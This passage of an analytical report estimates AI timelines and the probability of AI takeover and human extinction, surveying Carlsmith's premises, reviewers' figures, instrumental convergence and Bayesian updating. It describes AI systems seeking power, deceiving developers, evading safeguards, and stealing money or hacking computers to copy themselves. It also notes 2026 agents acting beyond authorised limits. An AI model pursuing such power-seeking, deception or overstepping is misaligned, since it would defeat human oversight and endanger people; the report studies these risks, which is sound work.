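| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

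These dates are less independent than they look, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from one company. The February date also depends on a small part of the full model's output. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than 4% of runs had such a large speed-up by November 2026. Data this surprising may mean that AI is advancing unusually fast, or that the model or METR's estimate is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in their model and reached no strong conclusion.

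The members used their own judgement to make the final forecasts after looking at all the results. All of them think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi agrees with the direction of these updates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

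### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

If METR is right, AI is helping to build better AI, which then helps more. Whether this feedback leads to explosive growth depends on how quickly the remaining research gets harder. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to build, each generation doubles the speed of research, and each needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The next two generations would take 9 months and just under 7, and the whole infinite series would take four years. If each generation instead made research only 1.5 times as fast and needed twice as much work, they would take 12, 16 and 21 months, so progress would slow down even as AI did more of the research.

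Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling of speed doesn't show whether it will. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

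The gap between individual productivity and overall progress is one reason for doubt. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's progress had only doubled. Exaggeration may explain part of the gap. The rest could exist because research also depends on things that faster workers don't supply, such as computing power for experiments.

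Human researchers still direct the work at Anthropic, so it cannot yet continue without them. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. It also reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch estimates the wider trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so OpenAI's pace is about 17% faster.

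The doubling at Anthropic also depends partly on newer internal models that outsiders can't use. TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* acknowledges that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and that its rate otherwise didn't change. That argument fails once the internal models are included.

Earlier in 2026, METR tested whether AI could improve AI training. It used a public contest in which volunteers had cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on reducing the time further. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did best, cutting it by about 1% and 1.5% respectively. METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour on each 1%, though it considers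 this figure very uncertain. On that estimate, AI achieved more than human labour for the same money only when budgets were small. Developers have since built more capable models.

Researchers disagree about where this leads. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of 25 interviewees described a similar path from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research by itself, but their predictions diverged after that point. Critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion expect diminishing returns, the case in which each generation takes longer than the last.

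### Counting the years without success

In 2021 Tom Davidson published a method for estimating the chance of AGI that doesn't use any trend in AI's abilities. It treats each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, as one attempt. Nobody knows the chance of success per attempt, so the forecaster chooses a probability f for the first year and lowers it as failures accumulate. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

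1 / (n + 1/f)

With f = 1/300, the chance of success falls from 1 in 300 in the first year to 1 in 370 after 70 failures. The drop is small because 70 failures are unsurprising when success is rare.

The chance of failure throughout the next century is the product of the chances of failure in each year, 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 468/469. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves 369/469, or 79%. The chance of success is the remaining 21%.

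| First-year chance f | Chance next year | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1 in 1,070 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 1 in 370 | 21% |
| 1/100 | 1 in 170 | 37% |

The differences between the rows come entirely from f, which the forecaster has to choose by comparing AI with other ambitious research goals. Laplace's rule of succession, a much older formula, is the special case f = 1/2. It gives 58% over the next century, but it assumes that researchers in 1956 had an even chance of building AGI within a year.

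Davidson's formula leaves out nearly all current evidence, because the only observation it uses is whether AGI exists yet. Someone who used it in 2012 with f = 1/300 would have put the chance of AGI in the next year at 1 in 356. Since then AI has learned to write software and reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the formula now gives a slightly lower chance, 1 in 370. It also gives a year with a few dozen researchers the same weight as a year of enormous investment.

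The formula is more useful for checking the views of people who dismiss the whole subject. Someone who distrusts every trend and starts from a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 should still give AGI about a 9% chance of arriving this century. The chance of superintelligence could be lower, since AGI might arrive without anything far more capable following it.

Cotra's 2020 model used more evidence. She estimated how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the economy, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then forecast when a developer could afford it. Her median forecast was around 2050. Forecasters had little else to measure at the time. They can now observe AI doing research tasks directly, so the model is mainly of historical interest.

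Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind later dates if AI completes several-week software projects by itself or automates more than half of AI research. METR's latest time horizon, about a working week, is roughly one or two doublings short of the first condition, at least for tasks that a computer can check.

### What could prevent arrival for a century

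Anything that could delay superintelligence beyond 2126, such as a lasting ban, a devastating war, or technical or resource limits, lowers p(A), the chance that it arrives within the century. Whether it arrives in 2027 or 2057 makes no difference to p(A).

Governments might ban the development of superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and either would make the dates they forecast too early. But a ban that lasted twenty years would leave eighty in which someone could still build superintelligence. A ban with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 5% chance of lasting a century, and one with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 37% chance. Enforcement would probably get harder over time, because cheaper chips and more efficient methods would let smaller groups break the ban in secret.

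A great war could destroy the few factories that make the most advanced chips, which might delay superintelligence by years or decades. A delay of a century would probably require the collapse of industrial society, or at least of the institutions that preserve technical knowledge. War could also speed up AI development, as governments looked for a military advantage.

Technical and resource limits are harder to assess. Companies' spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy for very long. An input that triples every year grows 59,000-fold in ten years, which no economy could supply if the input was already expensive at the start. Once spending slowed, further progress would have to come from cheaper computing, better methods or research done by AI. If these all gave diminishing returns, AI could stall short of superintelligence.

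AI's poor results on tasks that require judgement are some evidence for such a limit. But the limit would prevent superintelligence for a century only if nothing people or AI discover in that time overcomes it. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physical law allows human-level intelligence to use very little energy, though this doesn't prove that a machine can be far more intelligent than a human.

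### What happened to other species

People often compare humanity's position after superintelligence arrives with that of animals after humans arrived. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) derives numerical estimates from this and several other comparisons. Freitas-Groff calls each group of comparable past events a reference class. The table shows his weighted arithmetic means for the chance of extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI.

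| Reference class | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out when a more capable one appeared | 6.69% | 0–67% |
| Extinction caused by an invention that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 0.61–6.33% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.29% | Almost 0–58.5% |
| AI incidents, extended to one that kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0–0.10% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0.005% | 0–0.056% |

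The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, so the choice of comparison largely determines the answer. No invention has caused human extinction, so the figure for inventions also depends on a starting assumption. Freitas-Groff in effect adds half an imaginary extinction and half a survival to the record. With seven threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/8, or 6%. With 80, it is 0.5/81, or 0.6%.

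Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species comparison. Its upper limit of 67% is the share of megafauna genera (groups of related large-animal species) that disappeared shortly after humans arrived. Measured by species, the loss was 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and as far as he knows, none of the others has caused an extinction. He therefore also divides the 50% by eight to get 6.25% for a typical great ape, and by 450 to get 0.11% for a typical primate. The comparison also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, and plant-eaters didn't raise it.

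Freitas-Groff starts by weighting the estimates equally, then gives near-duplicates less weight and occasionally gives more to a comparison he finds especially convincing. The type of average also makes a large difference. The arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is 19%, while the geometric mean, calculated on the odds, is 4%. For all his species estimates, the weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and the geometric mean is 0.52%. A more detailed section of his document gives 8.24% for the same arithmetic mean, so the decimals don't mean much.

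The 50-year limit also requires a judgement about how fast AI would act, because humans took tens of thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna. Freitas-Groff considers the possibility that AI would act no faster than a biological species, in which case 50 years is too short for much to happen. He also uses Cotra's estimates of computation to consider an AI that could do as much thinking in that time as humanity did over its whole history.

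The 6.69% assumes that superhuman AI arrives, so it corresponds roughly to p(M given A) × p(E given M). However, the species in the comparison died out mostly because of hunting and habitat loss, not because of any plan to remove them. If superhuman AI has an 80% chance of arriving, the joint probability is about 5%.

This average rests on less evidence than the number of extinct species suggests. The megafauna extinctions are linked to the spread of a single species, humans, so they are closer to one case than to hundreds. Dividing by eight or 450 treats superintelligence as a randomly chosen ape or primate. If it would exceed people by as much as people exceed other animals, the human record is the relevant one and the divided figures are too low. But megafauna are the group that humans harmed most. Freitas-Groff's projection for all mammal species over the next 100 years is 16%.

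The comparison also fails because people will design the AI. Mammoths had no influence over what humans wanted, whereas developers can choose how to train an AI, test it and decide whether to release it. This should lower the risk, but how much depends on how well those methods work on a system more capable than its designers. People who believe they have made an AI safe may also give it control of weapons, factories and computer networks, which could create dangers that mammoths never faced.

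Humans are also unusually adaptable. Large animals that breed slowly are vulnerable even to light hunting, but people live on every continent, eat almost anything and can invent replacements for what they lose. These advantages would help more against an AI that harmed people as a side effect than against one that set out to kill everyone. They might even give an AI a reason to kill everyone, because adaptability and technology make people better able to resist it than any other animal.

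Other species have lost control of their surroundings far more often than they have died out. Humans use about half of the world's land, and monitored wildlife populations have fallen by 69% on average since 1970, but most of those species still exist. Freitas-Groff finds the same pattern when he averages across his reference classes. He estimates that superhuman AI would control about 16–26% of humanity's resources, and that the chance of human extinction by 2070 is 0.03–4%. A share of resources isn't a probability of takeover, so the two ranges can't be divided to give p(E given M). But they fit better with a future in which AI takes much of what people have and leaves survivors than with one in which it kills everyone.

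## Step-by-step arguments with a probability for each step

One way to estimate this probability is to list the events that would have to happen, estimate the chance of each one given those before it, and multiply the estimates. Readers who reject the result can then point to the step they disagree with. Comparisons with extinct species, by contrast, can produce a number without any account of how AI would come to harm people.

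In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in ten. His argument has two steps. He gave AI that outperforms people at almost every task roughly an even chance of arriving in that time, which implies a one in five chance of catastrophe if it arrives (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). Someone who now considers arrival 90% likely but keeps Ord's one in five would get 18%.

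Ord's second step covers nearly all the disputed questions, including whether developers can make such AI safe, whether they would release it if they couldn't, and whether it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith separates these questions in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considers AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands the world well enough to see what it could do with power over people. Such an AI could be worse than people at many other tasks, so it need not be a superintelligence.

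The table gives his 2021 estimates. Each one assumes that the rows above it are true.

| By 2070 | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
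| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In the third premise, Carlsmith counts an AI as safe if its objectives never lead it to seek power in any situation it actually meets, even if they would in others. He thinks it would be very difficult to build an AI that is safe in every possible situation, but he is much less sure how difficult it would be to meet this weaker standard. Ordinary testing should expose many problems. But an AI might behave well only until its release, and a company afraid of losing to a rival might release a system it knew to be unsafe.

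He doubts the fourth premise mainly because smaller accidents would probably come first and give people a chance to react. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina caused, so even if the fourth premise holds, humanity would still be far from permanently losing control.

Carlsmith warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. He had told one reviewer that he might raise the probability of the fifth premise, because AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to take over completely. Doubling that probability to 80% would by itself bring the overall estimate to 10%. In November 2025 he still put the probability that AI destroys or disempowers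 humanity in double digits. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he also wrote that he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the median person at Anthropic.

Events since 2021 mostly affect the first two premises. Forecasters now expect AGI sooner, and companies deliberately build AI agents and use them in their own research. Raising the first premise to 90% and the second to 100%, and leaving the rest unchanged, increases the product from 5% to 9%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is in the third, fourth and fifth premises.

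The first two premises correspond roughly to p(A), the chance of arrival, and multiply to 52%. The next three correspond to p(M given A), the chance that the AI is misaligned and powerful enough to prevail, and multiply to 10%. None of the six corresponds to p(E given M), the chance that nobody survives. The sixth is about whether permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe, and most people would call it one even if everyone lived. So Carlsmith's 5% isn't a probability of extinction. It also covers only the years up to 2070, and he says a later date would make it higher.

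### Why an AI might seek power whatever its goal

The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes could both use more money and computers, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. Power would help with any final goal, so a capable planner has a reason to get it and keep it.

Carlsmith contrasts an AI that seeks power with ordinary accidents such as nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or hide. The AI would work against the people trying to contain it. It might steal money, hack into computers to run more copies of itself, or pay people who don't know whom they are working for. Carlsmith emphasises that each of these could fail. Other people and AI systems would be defending the same computers, and factories and laboratories are hard to hide.

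Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the idea mathematically in 2021. In a small example, an AI can let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If someone ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that the best one requires the AI to stay on. If staying on gives it 99 outcomes to choose from, the chance is 99 in 100. In this sense, keeping options open is the better choice for most goals.

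Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal argument nor the theorems are enough to support Carlsmith's premises. He distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the last: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would actually pursue power, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

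Thorstad accepts the first claim but denies that the others follow from it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people seek power when doing so would greatly harm others, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Getting from the first claim to the third requires showing that an AI would care so little about the consequences that it would accept the ruin of humanity to gain power.

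An AI can be misaligned without preferring a world without humans. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The known examples of AI learning the wrong goal mostly come from simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Modern language models understand instructions much better. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

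That test shows that the model knows the right answer, but not that a more powerful AI would act on it. Carlsmith had already noted that a program built to lose at chess wouldn't start trying to win as it became more intelligent, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good". Thorstad himself observes that an AI that wanted to disempower humanity would gain nothing by saying so. A well-meaning AI and a deceptive one would therefore both give the answer he got.

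Carlsmith's argument also requires less than Thorstad's third claim, which is about a wide range of agents. The argument only requires that some deployed systems are willing to go that far and strong enough to succeed. But the bank example is still a good objection to treating power-seeking as automatic. The random ranking in the theorem has the same weakness, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. They train it on human writing and penalise behaviour they dislike, which could make dangerous goals much rarer than a count of all possible goals would suggest.

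Carlsmith gave the third premise a probability of only 40%, so he never claimed that instrumental convergence proves it. If Thorstad is right that the standard arguments don't establish the premise, its probability could still be 40%, or it could be 4%. Justifying a probability close to zero requires a positive reason to expect that the AI systems people build will be safe.

### What the reviewers thought

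Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and estimate the same premises. Carlsmith (2021) published their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and later added more, for a total of 12 public reviews. The reviewers include philosophers, AI safety researchers and two anonymous computer specialists. Open Philanthropy also paid the company Good Judgment to put the questions to 21 superforecasters.

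The table shows a selection. Ben Garfinkel studies AI governance, David Wallace is a philosopher of physics, and Eli Lifland now works with Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
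| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | Over 77% |

The 12 reviewers' overall estimates have a median of about 3% and a mean of about 17%. The reviewers had all read the same long report, so unfamiliarity with the argument doesn't explain their disagreement.

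The product of Kokotajlo's six probabilities is about 107 times the product of Garfinkel's. Their estimates differ by a factor of 5 on the difficulty of making AI safe, 3.2 on whether serious damage would grow into a takeover, 2.6 on when the AI would arrive and 1.8 on whether serious damage would happen at all. The other two premises together account for a factor of only 1.5. Wallace's total, by contrast, is low because he gave such AI a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. If he had given 80%, his figures would multiply to 14%.

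Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the superforecasters gave higher probabilities than he did for the first three premises and lower ones for the last three. Their probabilities for the first three multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%, and they thought it more likely than not that safe AI would be much harder to build than attractive unsafe AI. But their probabilities for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%, so they expected people to be able to contain the problem.

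The forecasters also gave the sixth premise only 40%. Carlsmith considers that premise largely a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record is little help. He revised his own view only somewhat after seeing their figures. Their written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he was unsure how much to trust their skill on such distant questions.

On a separate question with a longer deadline, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. That forecast comes much closer than their 1% to answering this report's question about the coming century, although it still counts catastrophes that leave survivors.

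### The case for near-certainty

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks that figure is far too low. Using a three-step version of the argument, he gives 85% for arrival by 2070, 95% for the difficulty of alignment and 95% for catastrophe if misaligned systems are released, for a product of 77%. Most of his hope comes from the possibility that people have more time than he expects, and he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

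Soares starts by arguing that an AI could gain an advantage over humans mostly by thinking well enough. A sufficiently intelligent AI could design microscopic machines that spread undetected into every human body and then kill everyone at once. It could get money online and hire people to do the physical work without ever meeting them, so it wouldn't need a robot army.

He also expects dangerous abilities to appear suddenly. He says he could do many things with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. If AI makes a similar jump in ability within a few weeks, there may be no period when it is powerful enough to cause a frightening accident but too weak to defeat humanity.

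That leaves very little time to solve alignment, and Soares doubts that it is easy. Evolution selected humans for reproduction over a vast number of generations, yet they invented condoms. Similarly, an AI trained hard towards one goal may end up caring about something else. Researchers would have to notice and fix this before the AI became too powerful to correct.

Finally, he expects people to fail to act on any warning they get. He calls Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, but governments didn't stop the research that makes viruses more dangerous. He thinks that research has little benefit and few defenders, so AI, which has large benefits and very rich defenders, would be even harder to stop.

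Eliezer Yudkowsky reaches an even higher figure by similar reasoning. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* describes his view that humanity is near the bottom of an S-shaped curve, where improvements barely change the chance of survival. Doubling the odds of survival raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 0.1% chance only to 0.2%. On this view, many things would have to improve together to make a noticeable difference.

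Carlsmith's replies to Soares mostly concern the pace of events. He compares AI to aeroplanes, which first flew a few hundred feet in 1903 and crossed the Atlantic only after years of gradual improvement. He expects researchers to have years of experience with AI systems capable enough to reveal something about the real problem. He thinks developers will probably release systems in limited settings first and withdraw them when something goes wrong. He also doubts that evolution is a close comparison, since nothing in evolution was watching for wrong goals or trying to prevent them.

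He found the example of pandemic research fairly persuasive but noted that much smaller disasters, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, changed the course of nuclear power. If an AI killed 50 million people and was then defeated, he would expect bans on research and even threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough but thought it very unlikely, because few AI systems would be strong enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everyone.

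Much therefore depends on whether AI becomes dangerous gradually or all at once. The trends described earlier show fast but fairly steady growth in AI ability, which so far fits Carlsmith's picture better. But steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete could still lead to a sudden change in what it can do to the world.

### The case for near-zero

David Thorstad's estimate in his review is about one in five million, far below even LeCun's 0.01%. It is that low almost entirely because he gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other figures, he would have got 0.7%.

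One of the anonymous reviewers, an academic computer scientist, also gave less than 0.001%, despite considering the AI almost certain to become feasible. This reviewer put the chance of high-impact failures above 80%, but the chance that they would lead to the loss of all human power far below 1%.

Sceptics doubt one or another of the later steps for several reasons. Wallace suspects that anyone who knows how to build AI with real goals and plans will also understand those goals, so the knowledge needed to build the dangerous system would also help people make it safe. Garfinkel thinks developers may find it easy in practice to select AI that doesn't seek power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who gave 0.5% overall, expects people to correct most failures using other AI systems, good computer security and control over chips, as long as progress isn't extremely sudden and AI systems don't deceive people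 together for a long time. He thinks any AI that people failed to correct would probably have values only slightly different from ours.

These are good reasons to reduce the probability of catastrophe, but it is hard to see how they reduce it to one in five million. If a reviewer is 99% sure that Wallace is right about goals, and the chance of catastrophe if Wallace is wrong is only one in a thousand, the total is already one in 100,000. A much lower estimate requires extreme confidence in a single argument, or several safeguards that fail independently. Independence is doubtful, because a very capable AI that deceived its developers would probably also be better at evading later safeguards.

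### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too low?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's method pushes the answer down, whatever the true probability is. People who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities, so they tend to give something near 50% for each step. Six steps at 50% multiply to 1.6%, and three multiply to 12.5%. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People may not fully make that assumption when they estimate the later probabilities.

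In an invented example, controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of five steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and someone who multiplies the five chances gets about 3%.

The correct probability that all five steps happen is 30%. Once the first step has happened, control is probably hard, so the chance of the second is 82%. After two steps, control is almost certainly hard, and the chances of the remaining three are 89%, 90% and 90%. Assigning 50% to every step ignores the evidence from earlier steps that control is hard.

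There is some evidence that splitting an argument into more steps lowers the probability people reach. Soares got 69% using all six of Carlsmith's premises, compared with 77% using three. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians for the premises multiply to 0.2%, but they gave 1% for the whole argument. Part of the superforecasters' gap may come from multiplying medians instead of each person's own figures.

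Direct estimates aren't necessarily better, as the inconsistent answers to AI Impacts' risk questions showed. No rule determines how many steps an argument should have, but Carlsmith points out that using fewer can hide how many things have to go wrong. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses four steps: AI becomes capable enough, some of it is misaligned, some of that misaligned AI seeks power, and this leads to catastrophic disempowerment.

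Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with estimates of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. If he had been writing something near 50% for each step, the shorter version should have given a much higher answer. But he admits he had already spent a long time thinking about the six-step version, so the two results aren't independent.

Soares recommends checking the estimate by treating survival as the outcome that needs several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers who take it seriously and handle it competently. Someone who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a survival probability of 22.5%. Assigning cautious probabilities to each step makes survival look unlikely, just as it did with catastrophe. If a person's two calculations imply risks of 5% and 77.5%, at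 least one set of numbers is wrong, and they should look for conditions that aren't necessary. For example, 20 years of preparation would help, but people might survive with 10.

Another objection to low products is that they leave out other routes to catastrophe. Someone might release an unsafe system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI. He would add only a percentage point or two for these other scenarios, because nearly all the ones he can think of satisfy most of his premises.

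Counting every AI-related catastrophe adds more. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that, if AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe is 6% from loss of control and 12% from all AGI-related causes. The other 6 percentage points include existing dangers that AI makes worse, such as war. They matter for policy, but mostly don't belong in an estimate of whether a superintelligence with its own aims will end humanity.

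### How many people would survive a takeover

Carlsmith's argument ends with people losing power, so estimating the probability of extinction also requires the probability that a takeover would leave nobody alive. Greenblatt puts this at about 25% over 300 years.

In 2023 Paul Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of one, which implies that half of all takeovers would kill most people. He didn't say how often everyone would die, so his probability of extinction given a takeover is at most about 50%. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* lists his probability of extinction as 20%, but that was his probability that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI. Of that 20%, 9 percentage points were for causes other than a takeover, such as a more destructive war.

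One critic of Greenblatt's estimate expects a future with either very few deaths or almost no survivors. If an AI's factories began to make the planet uninhabitable, people would fight, and either they would win or the AI would have a reason to exterminate them. Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals, for example, keep most patients alive during a pandemic until they run out of beds and staff, and then deaths rise sharply.

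The same critic compares this with air accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill half the passengers. The comparison is imperfect because everyone on an aeroplane is in the same crash, while humanity is spread across every continent and many remote islands, so a disaster that killed everyone in London might not reach Tasmania.

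The critic gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If the first two cases, which total 37%, are the only ones in which AI takes over, the chance of extinction or near-extinction given takeover is 29/37, or 78%. But AI might also take over while killing few people. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the chance would fall to 29/47, or 62%.

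An AI might leave people alive for reasons other than kindness. The world's roads, power stations and factories are built for human workers, so an AI that took over before it had enough robots would need people to run them. Carlsmith adds that an AI could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful services until people depended on it. Training might also remove the AI's willingness to harm people directly without removing its desire for control. If several AI systems competed for power, some might find human allies useful.

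The first of these reasons could disappear over time, because an AI that controlled factories could build the robots it lacked. Greenblatt's period of 300 years matters because people might survive the takeover and die later, when the AI no longer needed them.

The first five of Carlsmith's original premises give a 5.4% chance that humanity loses power by 2070. Multiplying this by Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after such a takeover gives a 1.4% chance of extinction overall, while using the critic's 78% gives 4.2%. The results differ about threefold even though both calculations use the same chance of takeover.

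### Updating on how AI behaves

All these estimates should change as people see how AI behaves. In 2026 AI agents run by several companies acted outside the limits of what people had authorised them to do. Bayes' rule shows how much an observation like this should change a probability. Let M mean that superintelligence would be misaligned and powerful if it arrived, and let B be the observed behaviour:

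p(M given B) = p(B given M) × p(M) / [p(B given M) × p(M) + p(B given not M) × p(not M)]

Someone who starts with a 20% chance of M might think there was a 60% chance of seeing such behaviour by now if M is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The new probability of M is 0.6 × 0.2 / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36, or 33%. Replacing 60% and 30% with 10% and 5% would give the same answer, because only the ratio between those two chances matters.

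The calculation is easier in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is twice as likely if the AI is misaligned as if it is not doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which is a probability of 33%.

| How many times as likely the behaviour is if M is true | New probability |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 56% |

People dispute the factor of two, not the arithmetic, because nobody can count how often agents misbehaved in worlds where superintelligence later turned out to be safe.

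Soares could argue for a factor well above two. If training reliably gave AI the goals its developers wanted, agents would rarely break limits they understood, and the companies that released these agents had strong reasons to prevent it. A sceptic could reply that new technology always has faults. Companies give today's agents imperfect instructions and weak restrictions, so the agents would sometimes overstep even if the problem were easy to fix within a few years. The factor would then be close to one.

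An agent that secretly collects resources for its own purposes would be much stronger evidence for the power-seeking in Carlsmith's fourth premise than one that breaks a rule to finish an assigned task. The second agent has shown poor judgement or too little respect for limits.

The factor could be below one. Carlsmith expects accidents to lead to better safeguards, and visible failures in weak systems give people more time to respond than hidden ones. If a world heading for catastrophe is more likely to contain AI that hides its intentions until it can win, then open misbehaviour is slightly reassuring. But it is reassuring only if people respond to it, and Soares expects that they won't.

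Applying the same factor to every incident would also be a mistake. Three independent incidents, each twice as likely under misalignment, would raise a 20% probability of misalignment to 67%. But if one flaw in training caused all three, the second and third add little evidence, and the probability should stay close to the 33% reached after the first.

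## Turning a probability into an expected loss

An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so it depends on what people include in the loss. They can count the deaths of everyone alive when extinction happens, convert those deaths into money, or add all the people who would have been born later. The examples below use a 1% extinction risk because it is easy to scale, not because it is the best estimate.

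### Lives and money

About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance that everyone dies means 83 million expected deaths, while roughly 62 million people die each year. If people now alive have 40 more years on average, the expected loss is 3.3 billion years of life.

To compare deaths with costs, governments use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from people's choices about small risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,000 a year for a job with an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Together they receive an extra $10 million a year for an average of one additional death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use values close to this. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) multiplies $10 million by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per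 person, more than a year of US economic output per head. The total for about 340 million Americans is $34 trillion.

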